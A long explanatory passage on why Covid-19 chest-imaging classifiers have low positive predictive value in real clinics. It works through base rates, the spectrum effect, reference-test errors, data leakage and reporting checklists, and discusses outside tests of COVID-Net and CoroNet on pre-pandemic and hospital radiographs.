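The specificity of 37% is out of date. Al Khalil, Absi and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of COVID-19 at a Glance*, note that Cochrane's estimate for CT rose from 18.1% in September 2020 to 80.0% in March 2021. They suggest that later studies defined a positive scan more clearly and may have been of higher quality. With a specificity of 80.0% and a sensitivity of 87.9%, the PPV is 33% at a prevalence of 10%, more than double the earlier figure, but still only 4% at a prevalence of 1%.

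The PPV of RT-PCR also depends on prevalence. The *Radiology* meta-analysis put it at 47.3% in the country with the lowest prevalence (1.0%) and 96.4% in the country with the highest (22.9%). Both figures correspond to a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Why people mistake sensitivity for PPV

The definitions of sensitivity (the share of infected patients who are flagged) and PPV (the share of flagged patients who are infected) differ only in the order of the two groups. Their values can also be equal. If a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% and half the test set is infected, its PPV is also 95%. Someone used to balanced test sets may never see the two values differ.

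In a version of the standard breast-screening example from *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, 1% of women have cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those with it and 9.6% of those without it. Of 10,000 women, 80 have a true positive result and about 950 have a false one, so the PPV is 7.8%. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the PPV at 70–80%, close to the sensitivity. Ignoring the disease's prevalence like this is called base-rate neglect.

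Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care in 2018 and 2019. One question described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median estimate of the PPV was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test would flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not.

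The sensitivity in that question was 100%, so respondents who answered 95% had not simply repeated it. They had probably made the same reversal with the uninfected, reading the 5% false-positive rate as the share of positive results that are false instead of the share of uninfected people who test positive.

Morgan and colleagues also asked about a case much closer to the use of Covid-19 classifiers: a 35-year-old smoker with five days of fever, productive cough and worsening breathlessness. The median estimate of the chance of pneumonia was 80% before a chest radiograph and 95% after a positive one. The research evidence supported 25–42% before and 46–65% after.

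These estimates imply that respondents gave a positive radiograph a median likelihood ratio of 4.8, when the evidence supported 2.6. But their starting estimate of 80% caused more of the error. Correcting only the likelihood ratio would have brought their answer to 91%, while correcting only the base rate would have brought it to 62–78%. Here the doctors assumed far too high a base rate rather than ignoring it. Over half of the respondents were still in residency training, but fully qualified doctors made errors of similar size.

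Presenting the numbers in a different format can help clinicians interpret them. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* cites an experiment in which 8% of estimates were correct when clinicians received sensitivity and specificity, 34% when they received a likelihood ratio, and 73% when they received a graphic. Counts of people, as in the clinic example above, have a similar advantage because it is clear which group each number describes. A developer could therefore help a hospital by printing "of 1,048 flagged patients, 394 are infected" next to the sensitivity.

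### Estimating the local base rate

The prevalence in the formula is the infected share of the patients the hospital will run the classifier on. The infected share of the city's population is a different figure, usually far lower than the share among people who come to hospital with a cough. The national share of tests that are positive is also different, because it depends on who can get a test. A country that tests only the severely ill will report a higher share than one that tests anyone who asks, even if the virus is equally common in both. The *Radiology* meta-analysis used this national share for its prevalence range of 1.0% to 22.9% outside China.

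A hospital can get a better estimate of the base rate by giving an RT-PCR test to all recent patients who meet the criteria for the classifier, for example everyone who had a chest radiograph in the emergency department last week. Testing only patients whom a doctor already suspects of having Covid-19 would make the estimate too high. If 10 of 200 eligible patients test positive, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 9.0%. For the networks of Hall and colleagues, the uncertainty in the base rate alone means the PPV could be anywhere from 22% to 53%.

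The errors of RT-PCR also affect the count. If the true prevalence is *p*, the share of positive tests is *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (share positive − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The *Radiology* meta-analysis found a pooled sensitivity of 89% for RT-PCR. At that sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1%, if 5% of tests are positive, the prevalence is 4.5%. The correction is small here, but if only 1% of tests were positive, all of those positives could be false.

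*Ruling out COVID-19 by chest CT at emergency admission*, a study of 165 patients at a time of low prevalence, shows how much PPV can depend on the reference test. RT-PCR alone identified five infected patients, or 3.0%. When the researchers also counted positive antibody tests, the reported sensitivity implies 13 infected patients, or 7.9%. CT flagged 19 patients, so its PPV was 26% against RT-PCR alone and 58% when antibody tests were included.

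Any estimate of the base rate soon goes out of date. *The sensitivity and specificity of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19* reports that 601 of 1,014 patients (59%) in a series from Wuhan in early 2020 had a positive RT-PCR. At that base rate, even the CT of the time had a PPV above 50%. A hospital that adopted a classifier during such a wave would see mostly correct positives at first and could wrongly conclude that the classifier rarely raised false alarms.

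The base rate can change quickly. If an emergency department receives 40 patients a day with coughs from other causes and two with Covid-19, the base rate is 4.8%. If Covid-19 admissions then double every week while the others stay constant, the department receives 32 Covid-19 patients a day after four weeks, and the base rate is 44%. The networks of Hall and colleagues would raise about three false alarms a day throughout, but their PPV would rise from 36% to 90% because the number of true positives grows. The PPV would fall again as Covid-19 admissions declined.

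Other diseases also affect the base rate. If influenza doubled the number of patients without Covid-19 to 80 a day, the odds that a patient had Covid-19 would halve, even if the number of Covid-19 patients stayed the same. A hospital therefore needs to repeat the count regularly, perhaps weekly during a wave, and whenever it changes which patients it tests.

Updating the prevalence gives the correct predictive value only if the sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same. AuntMinnieEurope's *Chest experts unveil COVID-19 findings at RSNA meeting* describes how CT performed at a hospital in Piacenza, Italy, during the first outbreak and during a week in April 2020, after 28 days of lockdown. Sensitivity was about the same in both periods, but specificity was lower during the outbreak.

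## Checking the comparison patients and the reference test

The false-positive rate of CT differed between two periods at one hospital in Piacenza. A classifier's false-positive rate can differ far more between a test set and a clinic, because it depends on which uninfected people the researchers chose for comparison and how they established that those people were uninfected.

### Different false-positive rates for different patients

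Heart failure can fill the lungs with fluid, which shows up as haze on a radiograph. A classifier will usually flag patients with heart failure or another viral pneumonia more often than healthy people. The example below uses invented rates for a hospital with 900 uninfected patients.

| Uninfected patients | Number | Share flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lungs | 500 | 1% | 5 |
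| Heart failure | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| Other viral pneumonia | 150 | 30% | 45 |
| Total | 900 | 8.3% | 75 |

Researchers who tested this classifier only on people with healthy lungs would report a specificity of 99%. If the hospital also has 100 infected patients and the classifier flags 80 of them, the hospital would expect 9 false positives and a PPV of 90% based on the published specificity. It would actually get 75 false positives and a PPV of 52%, even though it used the correct base rate.

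The overall false-positive rate also changes with the season. If influenza brought in another 150 patients with viral pneumonia, the rate would rise to 11.4% and PPV would fall to 40%. A hospital that allowed for the lower base rate but not the higher false-positive rate would expect a PPV of 48%.

Published false-positive rates correspond to different rows of this table. Hall and colleagues measured a rate of 6.88% in people with other types of pneumonia, while Marsico and colleagues measured 26% in people with normal radiographs. Neither rate measures false positives in people with heart failure.

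Some studies used young children as the comparison group for adults with Covid-19. In a 2021 systematic review, Roberts and colleagues examined 62 papers on machine learning for Covid-19 imaging. Sixteen of them used a public collection of pneumonia radiographs from children aged one to five, often without mentioning the children's ages. A network can separate those children from adults with Covid-19 by the size of the chest, and its specificity would then not show how often it mistakes pneumonia in adults for Covid-19.

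### The spectrum effect

Test performance varies with the mix of people tested, which epidemiologists call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent how a test would perform in practice.

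The effect occurs because most diseases run on a continuum from absent to clearly present, and most test errors occur near the dividing line. A study that compares very sick patients with healthy volunteers leaves out the people near that line. In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test applied to a single population, 20% of whom were ill, had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the ill and the well formed two separate clusters, as they might if researchers recruited them from different places, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%. PPV rose from 81% to 96% with no change in the base rate.

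They also give a hypothetical case of a family doctor choosing a test for a bacterial infection that 10% of his patients with cold symptoms have. One study took its infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and its controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. Those figures give the doctor a PPV of 78%. A second study of the same test, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a PPV of 50%.

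The first of those studies has a case–control design, in which researchers recruit people with and without the disease separately. They decide how many of each to recruit, so the PPV in their data reflects that decision. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* therefore treats predictive values as unobtainable from an ordinary case–control study.

According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, Lijmer and colleagues examined 184 studies of diagnostic tests and found that case–control designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). This ratio is the odds of a positive result in infected people divided by the odds of one in uninfected people. For a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, it is 4 divided by 1/19, or 76.

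If the true ratio were a third of that and all the error were in the specificity, the specificity would be 86%, and PPV at a base rate of 10% would fall from 64% to 39%. Attributing all the error to specificity is pessimistic, since *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found that design faults generally affect sensitivity more than specificity. If the error were split evenly between the two, PPV would be 48%.

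The size of the effect for any one test is hard to predict. A later analysis of 487 studies estimated a 4.9-fold inflation from comparing severe cases with healthy people, but only five of the studies had that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. A 2026 meta-analysis of AI for a hip disease, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, found the reverse, with pooled specificity of 93% in eight studies with healthy controls and 96% in four whose controls had other diseases. The two groups of studies tested different programs, though, which may explain the difference.

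Moving a test to a place where the disease is rarer can also improve its specificity. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a test developed on hospital patients typically has higher specificity and lower sensitivity in primary care, where fewer of the uninfected people are borderline cases. A classifier could therefore raise fewer false alarms in a screening clinic than on a ward of coughing patients, but still many more than it did on healthy volunteers.

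### One network design on two groups of patients

In *A comparison of Covid-19 early detection between convolutional neural networks and radiologists*, Albiol, Albiol and colleagues (2022) trained a DenseNet-121 network on each of two collections of radiographs. One was COVIDx, the public collection that Wang and colleagues assembled for COVID-Net. The other came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, where doctors had ordered a Covid-19 test for every patient, including those who turned out to be uninfected. The Spanish test set contained only radiographs from a patient's first visit, when the disease is hardest to see.

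On COVIDx, the network had a sensitivity of 89% and a PPV of 98%. With 100 Covid-19 images and 200 others, that means two false positives, a false positive rate of 1%. On the Spanish images, it found 237 of 310 positives (76%) and wrongly flagged 112 of 526 negatives (21%). If 5% of patients had Covid-19, the PPV would be 82% based on the COVIDx figures and 16% based on the Spanish figures.

Because Albiol and colleagues trained the network separately on each collection, the training data may explain part of the gap. But they had far more Covid-19 images from Spain than COVIDx contained, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause. The patients in the Spanish collection were probably harder to tell apart.

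Cochrane's 2022 review provides another benchmark, the accuracy of people reading radiographs. It excluded case–control studies and studies that left out patients whose images looked normal. Sensitivity and specificity both averaged about 73%, with wide 95% intervals (64.1% to 80.5% for sensitivity and 61.9% to 82.2% for specificity). Specificity in the individual studies ranged from 24% to 93%. The pooled figures give a PPV of 82% at the 62% base rate in those studies, but only 13% at a base rate of 5%.

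The X-ray classifiers pooled by Poly and colleagues had a specificity of 97%, about 24 percentage points higher than that of the human readers. Greater skill could explain some of the gap. When Albiol and colleagues set their combined networks to the same specificity as each of five radiologists, the networks always found more of the infected patients than the radiologist did. But their specificity on the full Spanish test set was only 81%, which suggests that easier comparison patients account for much of the 97%.

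### Errors in the reference test

Researchers count a false positive when the classifier flags a patient who tests negative on RT-PCR, so an infection that RT-PCR misses can be counted as the classifier's error. For example, if 200 of 1,000 patients are infected, RT-PCR detects 160 of them, and a perfect classifier flags exactly the 200, then 40 correct flags are counted as false positives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
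|---|---|---|---|
| RT-PCR positive | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| RT-PCR negative | 40 | 800 | 840 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 40 infected patients whom RT-PCR missed count as false positives, so the classifier appears to have a PPV of 80% and a specificity of 95.2% (800 out of 840), when both are really 100%.

Apparent specificity falls further as the base rate rises. If 600 of the 1,000 patients were infected, RT-PCR would miss 120 of them, and the perfect classifier's apparent specificity would be 400 out of 520, or 77%. This may be one reason CT looked less specific in Piacenza during the outbreak.

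False positives from RT-PCR lower a classifier's apparent sensitivity more when infection is rare. If 10 of 1,000 patients are infected, and RT-PCR detects 8 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it gives about 18 positive results. A perfect classifier would agree with only 8 of those, so it would seem to miss more than half of all infections.

An imperfect reference test can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Suppose the 40 patients whom RT-PCR missed in the table had so little disease that their lungs were clear, and the classifier missed them too. It would then flag the same 160 patients as RT-PCR and score 100% on every measure, while missing a fifth of the infected patients. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, a 2025 article, likewise points out that a restrictive reference test can raise the estimated sensitivity of another tuberculosis test,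 particularly if the two tend to detect the same patients.

The counts alone are not enough to tell which test is wrong. *The sensitivity and specificity of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19* illustrated this by treating CT as the reference and judging RT-PCR against it. In the table above, the same calculation would give RT-PCR a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 100%, which happen to be the true values.

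Cochrane found eight small studies of infected patients whose first RT-PCR was negative. Of the 177 patients, who all later tested positive, about 76% (interval 45% to 92%) had already had a positive CT scan. A study that relied on the first swab would have counted those scans as false positives. The 76% cannot be used to estimate what share of apparent false positives are really infections, because every patient was infected.

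Repeat swabs and antibody tests catch some infections that a single swab misses. Albiol and colleagues counted patients as infected if any RT-PCR or antibody test was positive, although some of their negative patients may have had only one swab. Every patient needs the extra tests. If researchers retest only the patients whom the classifier flagged, they can reclassify false positives as true positives but will never find infections that both the classifier and the first swab missed. Lijmer and colleagues found that studies with different reference tests for positive and negative results overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio by a factor of 2.2.

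RT-PCR does not show what uninfected patients have instead of Covid-19. Roberts and colleagues note that doctors often diagnosed other types of pneumonia from the image alone, so the classifier was tested against a doctor's reading of the same image. Many large public collections use software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives the example of a lymphoma patient with well-aerated lungs, whose image the software labelled as pneumonia although the radiologist had found nothing "to suggest pneumonia". A test set with many such errors would be too easy, because some of its "pneumonia" patients would have clear lungs.

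### Infected patients with normal radiographs

Infected patients with clear radiographs would be a problem even with a perfect reference test. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, the expert radiologist found typical signs in 79.0% of the 547 infected patients, leaving about 115 without them. The NPV was 48.4%, so just over half of the patients the expert cleared were infected. The five radiologists in the Spanish study, who read first-visit images, did worse, finding between 15% and 56% of infected patients when only the images they considered probable Covid-19 are counted.

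Patients labeled "Covid-19" whose radiographs look healthy cause problems in training as well as testing. Training on their images tends to make the network either flag healthy-looking lungs or rely on some other feature that predicts the label, and both can produce false positives. Excluding these patients makes the network's task easier, but the measured sensitivity then applies only to patients with visible disease, whom a hospital cannot identify before taking the radiograph.

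A sensitivity above 95% among patients at their first visit should therefore raise suspicion. Albiol and colleagues suggest that a network may detect changes too faint for the human eye. They also concede that their network may respond to signs of male sex or obesity, which are associated with severe Covid-19.

### Several images of one patient

Hospital patients with Covid-19 often have a new radiograph every few days. If researchers divide the images at random, images of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets. The network can then classify a test image using a pacemaker or an unusual rib that it learned to associate with a label during training.

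Goldstein, Keidar and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks*, kept all of each patient's images in the same set to prevent leakage between the training and test sets. Their data, from four Israeli hospitals, included 1,191 images of 360 infected patients (3.3 each) and 1,135 images of 1,024 uninfected patients (1.1 each). If 15% of the images had gone into the test set at random, a test image from a patient with three images would have had a 98% chance (1 − 0.15²) of having at least one other image of that patient in the training set. Most uninfected patients had only one image, so the leak would have helped the network mainly with infected patients.

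With no patient in both the training and test sets, ResNet-50 correctly flagged 156 of 179 Covid-19 images and wrongly flagged 13 of 171 other images, all taken on the same machines before the pandemic. VGG16 correctly flagged the same number of Covid-19 images but wrongly flagged 20 of the others. At a base rate of 5%, these rates give PPVs of 38% and 28%.

Repeated images also make a test set smaller than it looks. At 3.3 images per patient, the 179 Covid-19 images come from only about 54 patients, and a confidence interval calculated as if they came from 179 people will be too narrow. Goldstein and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ten random samples of the data and reported an interval of 80% to 94% for its specificity. With specificity in that range, the PPV at a base rate of 5% could be from 19% to 43%.

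To estimate a false-positive rate of about 5% to within one percentage point either way, researchers need roughly 1,800 uninfected patients, or about 460 to estimate it to within two points. They also need enough patients of each kind. If a test set includes 20 uninfected people with heart failure and the classifier flags none of them, its actual false-positive rate for such patients could still be as high as 17%.

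Training and test images can overlap even when researchers divide them carefully. Roberts and colleagues describe "Frankenstein datasets", which are assembled from existing collections and published under a new name. In one study they reviewed, the researchers claimed to have tested their network on outside data, but the test collection contained both of the collections they had used for training.

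### The 2021 review of Covid-19 imaging models

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that introduced machine-learning models for diagnosing Covid-19, or predicting its course, from chest radiographs or CT scans. Their search returned 2,212 records, and 320 remained after they read the full texts. They then excluded 258 of these for inadequate documentation. Among the rejected deep-learning papers, 61% did not properly explain how the researchers chose the final model, and 58% did not properly explain how they prepared the images.

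Of the 62 remaining papers, 22 diagnosed Covid-19 from radiographs. Roberts and colleagues judged 55 of the 62 to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect and could not rule it out in the other seven. The most common fault was the choice of patients, which put 45 papers at high risk. In 48 papers, the researchers tested the model only on data from the same source as the training data. Of the 37 deep-learning papers, 23 gave no confidence intervals. Hardly any of the 62 stated the threshold used to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

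The review concluded that none of the models, as published in the first nine months of the pandemic, was of potential clinical use. A high risk of bias means that a reported figure may be wrong, but it does not indicate the size of the error. The review excluded 258 papers, some from leading journals, because their documentation was inadequate, so it did not establish how well their models worked.

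### What the checklists require

Several checklists now cover these points. STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, is the closest fit for a Covid-19 classifier. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, describe how more than 240 people took part in drawing it up, and how it adds or modifies 18 items relative to the 2015 version of STARD. These are the items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* that bear most directly on PPV:

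| Subject | What researchers must report | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Error counts | A cross-tabulation of the classifier's results against the reference test | 30 |
| Precision | Accuracy estimates with, for example, 95% confidence intervals | 31 |
| Threshold | The cut-off, the reason for it, and whether they set it in advance | 15c |
| Prevalence | Whether the condition is distributed in the data as expected among the intended patients | 28 |
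| Comparison patients | The alternative diagnoses of those without the condition | 26b |
| Infected patients | How severe their disease was | 26a |
| Reference test | What it was and why they chose it | 16a, 16b |
| Sample size | The intended size and how they determined it | 22 |

If a study complied with item 30, readers would not have to reconstruct the counts. No item requires researchers to recalculate PPV for the place where the classifier will be used, but a hospital can use the cross-tabulation to do so.

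*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides reporting guidance for clinical prediction models built with regression or machine learning. It is relevant when a classifier's score is meant to be read as a patient's probability of infection.

A fully reported study can still be unsound, so reviewers need a separate tool to judge bias. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Reviewers also use it to judge whether the patients and setting match the intended use, which should reveal an unrealistic base rate or a comparison group of children. According to its glossary, the same people should not appear in both training and test data, and imprecision means wide confidence intervals from a small test sample. The glossary also lists calibration, the agreement between predicted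 and observed probabilities, as a measure of performance.

Roberts and colleagues screened deep-learning papers using the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM), whose criteria include confidence intervals, testing on outside data and the demographics of each part of the dataset. Albiol and colleagues published a completed CLAIM checklist with their study and reported all four error counts. However, they chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, apparently on the test images themselves, which tends to make both figures slightly higher than they would be on new patients.

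## Testing on radiographs taken before Covid-19 existed

RT-PCR misses some infections, so a researcher who relies on it to decide which patients are uninfected will count some correct detections as false positives. Radiographs taken before December 2019 avoid this problem. Nobody had yet identified a case of Covid-19, so any of these images that a classifier flags as Covid-19 is a false positive. The false-positive rate is the fraction of images flagged.

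Old radiographs are also plentiful, so they allow a more precise estimate of the false positive rate. COVID-Net's one false positive in 200 images gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 2.8%. If 200,000 images gave the same rate of 0.5%, the interval would be 0.47% to 0.53%.

No one in such a test is infected, so it cannot measure sensitivity or PPV. It does set a ceiling on PPV, which the classifier would reach if it found every infected patient:

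highest possible PPV = prevalence / (prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If a classifier flags 20% of radiographs taken before Covid-19 existed, it may also flag 20% of uninfected patients in a clinic. In that case, if 5% of the clinic's patients are infected, its PPV is at most 21%.

### Two networks and three old collections

Banerjee, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?*, tested two networks, COVID-Net and CoroNet, on radiographs taken before Covid-19 existed, using the developers' published weights.

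Khobahi, Agarwal and Soltanalian designed *CoroNet* to cope with the shortage of Covid-19 images. In April 2020 they had only 89 for training, compared with 16,487 other images. They first trained two autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. One learned to rebuild healthy lungs and the other lungs with non-Covid pneumonia. An autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so subtracting the rebuilt image from the original leaves a residual image in which the unfamiliar parts stand out. A ResNet-18 then classifies the radiograph from three residual images, one from each autoencoder and one that combines the two.

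In the developers' own test, CoroNet found 9 of 10 Covid-19 images and wrongly flagged 1 of 1,943 others. That is a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a PPV of 90%.

Banerjee and colleagues used three public collections of old radiographs. The rates below are recomputed from their counts.

| Collection | Origin | Images | Flagged by COVID-Net | Flagged by CoroNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Stanford, 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 123,610 (55.3%) | 2,970 (1.3%) |
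| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 88,068 (23.4%) | 2,183 (0.58%) |
| ChestX-ray14 | US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 523 (0.47%) | 21 (0.02%) |

COVID-Net classified 55.3% of the Stanford images as Covid-19, although the newest dated from 2017. At that false-positive rate and a base rate of 5%, its PPV could not exceed 8.7%, even if it detected every case. At its false-positive rate on MIMIC-CXR, the maximum would be 18.4%.

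Some of the printed rates are wrong. The text gives COVID-Net's rate on ChestX-ray14 as 0.05%, but the correct figure, in the paper's table of results, is 0.5%. CoroNet's rate on MIMIC-CXR appears as 0.06% instead of 0.58% because the number of images it called healthy has an extra digit (3,749,279 instead of 374,927). The paper's key points also mention a false-positive rate of up to 61% on images from before Covid-19, but the highest such rate was 55.3%. The 61% comes from images that Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, took in 2020.

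The test counts only false positives for Covid-19. COVID-Net classified another 90,007 CheXpert images as pneumonia, while the collection's labels list pneumonia in 6,047. These errors do not affect the 55.3% figure.

On CheXpert, most of the false positives had hazy patches in the lungs (lung opacity) or fluid around them, both of which also occur in patients with infections. A difficult mix of patients might therefore explain part of the high rate, but it cannot explain the results on MIMIC-CXR, where most of the images that COVID-Net flagged were labelled as free of chest disease. Banerjee and colleagues suspected that breathing tubes and other devices also triggered false positives.

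### Why ChestX-ray14 gave so few false positives

COVID-Net's false-positive rate was more than 100 times as high on CheXpert as on ChestX-ray14. Banerjee and colleagues suggested that ChestX-ray14 has more images with nodules and masses and fewer with lung opacity, which is easy to mistake for Covid-19.

The training data are a more likely explanation. Both networks learned from COVIDx, whose images without Covid-19 came mostly from a pneumonia-detection contest run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The contest images are part of ChestX-ray14, according to *Deep learning-based classification for lung opacities in chest x-ray radiographs*. In the version of COVIDx that Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) examined in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, all the normal images and 4,305 of the 4,347 pneumonia images came from the contest.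 CoroNet's 16,487 training images without Covid-19 could therefore include up to 15% of the ChestX-ray14 images that Banerjee and colleagues tested it on.

The false-positive rates fit this explanation. COVID-Net flagged 0.5% of the uninfected images in its developers' test and 0.47% in ChestX-ray14. CoroNet flagged 0.05% and 0.02%, respectively. The similar performance on both sets suggests that ChestX-ray14 was hardly an outside test.

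A network can do well on pre-Covid radiographs without learning anything about the disease. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case in which all images of one class come from one collection and most of them have a white rectangle in the corner. The classifier learns to detect the rectangle, then fails on images of the same class that lack it. In COVIDx, the Covid-19 images came from new collections and nearly all the others from the NIH. A network could learn to label NIH images as negative for Covid-19, which would keep its false-positive rate low on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 but would not help on images from Stanford.

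Harkness and colleagues retrained COVID-Net and CoroNet on COVIDx to check whether the problem was specific to the published weights. They tested both models on 1,995 CheXpert images and 1,096 Covid-19 images from a collection they had kept out of the training data. COVID-Net's three-class accuracy fell from 86% on COVIDx to 38% on these images, and CoroNet's fell from 88% to 35%. Labelling every image Covid-19 would also have given an accuracy of 35%.

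The old collection must therefore be one the developers did not use. If they added CheXpert to the training data as examples without Covid-19, the false-positive rate on CheXpert would probably drop sharply, but the classifier might raise just as many false alarms in a clinic.

### A likelihood ratio of 1

Banerjee and colleagues also ran both networks on 4,176 radiographs taken between January and May 2020 from 1,786 patients at four Emory hospitals. They counted an image as positive if the patient had a positive RT-PCR within three days of it. By this definition, 2,044 images (48.9%) were positive.

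| | COVID-Net | CoroNet |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,255 | 129 |
| False negatives | 789 | 1,915 |
| False positives | 1,296 | 193 |
| True negatives | 836 | 1,939 |
| Sensitivity | 61.4% | 6.3% |
| False-positive rate | 60.8% | 9.1% |
| PPV | 49.2% | 40.1% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 50.1% | 49.5% |

(The paper gives COVID-Net's false-positive rate as 61.1%, which is the share of all images that it flagged, infected or not.)

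COVID-Net flagged infected and uninfected patients almost equally often, so its likelihood ratio was about 1. A positive result therefore barely changed the probability that an image came from an infected patient, raising it from 48.9% to 49.2%.

COVID-Net flagged 1,255 of the images from infected patients, only six more than the 1,249 or so expected from flagging 61.1% of all images at random. The 95% interval for its likelihood ratio is 0.96 to 1.06, and the true uncertainty is somewhat greater because many patients had more than one image. By comparison, two radiologists in *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, had likelihood ratios of 2.86 and 4.57 on 110 patients.

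A test is uninformative if its PPV equals the prevalence in the test set, because its likelihood ratio is then 1.

CoroNet, by contrast, flagged only 322 images and missed 94% of the infected ones. Its likelihood ratio was below 1, so a positive result made infection slightly less likely. Treating the images it cleared as positive instead would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.03, which is too low to be useful. CoroNet had found 9 of 10 cases in its developers' test. That result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 55%, but not with 6%, so the test's small size does not explain the drop in sensitivity.

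The two accuracies are nearly identical because about half of the images were positive, so flagging too many images lowered accuracy about as much as flagging too few. Always answering "negative" would have been correct for 51.1% of images, slightly more than either network classified correctly. At a base rate of 5%, the same error rates would give accuracies of 40% for COVID-Net and 87% for CoroNet. Their PPVs would be 5.0% and 3.5%, no better than picking patients at random.

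In the Emory data, an image counted as negative if the patient had no positive RT-PCR within three days, even if the patient tested positive at another time. Some of the false positives may therefore show real Covid-19 pneumonia, for example if they were taken a week after the swab. The paper lists 1,786 Covid-19 cases, the same as the total number of patients, so there may be many mislabelled images. Radiographs taken before Covid-19 existed do not have this problem.

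Infected patients among the negatives would probably not explain COVID-Net's poor performance. Suppose half of the 2,132 negative images came from infected patients, and the network flagged these as often as it flagged images from the other infected patients. It would still have flagged 60.2% of the images from uninfected patients, for a likelihood ratio of 1.02. The ratio would be higher if the network flagged the later images more often, as it might if those patients were sicker. But it also flagged 55.3% of the CheXpert images, none of which can show Covid-19, and this indicates a real false-positive bias.

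These results apply to weights from the first months of the pandemic. *COVID-Net CXR-2* (Pavlova and Terhljan, 2021) presented a successor trained on more patients, with a sensitivity of 95.5% and a PPV of 97.0%. Like the original's, this PPV depends on the share of infected patients in the test set.

Training on hospital data made the original designs more informative. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, trained versions of both designs on radiographs from 25 British hospital centres and tested them on 11,204 radiographs from Leeds, 16% of which came from infected patients. Both had a PPV of 28%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. That is better than at Emory, although the patients were different. Most positive results were still wrong for both.

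### A second outside test, in Lima

In *Evaluation of multiple open-source deep learning models for detecting and grading COVID-19* (*Journal of Medical Imaging*, 2021), Risman, Trelles and Denning tested COVID-Net on radiographs of 129 patients at a hospital in Lima, Peru, from February to April 2020. All had an RT-PCR test, and 22 (17%) were positive.

COVID-Net had a sensitivity of 59.1% and an accuracy of 66.7%, so it found 13 of the 22 infected patients and classified 86 of the 129 patients correctly. It therefore produced 73 true negatives and 34 false positives among the 107 uninfected patients. Its false-positive rate was 32%, its PPV was 28% and its likelihood ratio was 1.9 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.9). A positive result carried some information, unlike at Emory. One of the two radiologists in the study also found 13 infected patients but had only 11 false positives, for a PPV of 54%.

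(The figures for the other radiologist conflict. The reported sensitivity of 36% means 8 infected patients found, but the text also says that both radiologists identified the same 13.)

Risman and colleagues compared COVID-Net with CheXNet, a network that researchers at Stanford had trained before the pandemic to detect pneumonia and 13 other conditions. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen infected patient receives a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. CheXNet's AUC was 0.78 and COVID-Net's was 0.67. With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.17). Still, a network trained without any Covid-19 images did at least as well as one built to detect the disease. CheXNet may have been detecting pneumonia of any kind, which would make it prone to false positives in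 a clinic with many other pneumonia patients. Both radiologists identified another type of pneumonia in only seven of the Lima patients, which is too few to test this.

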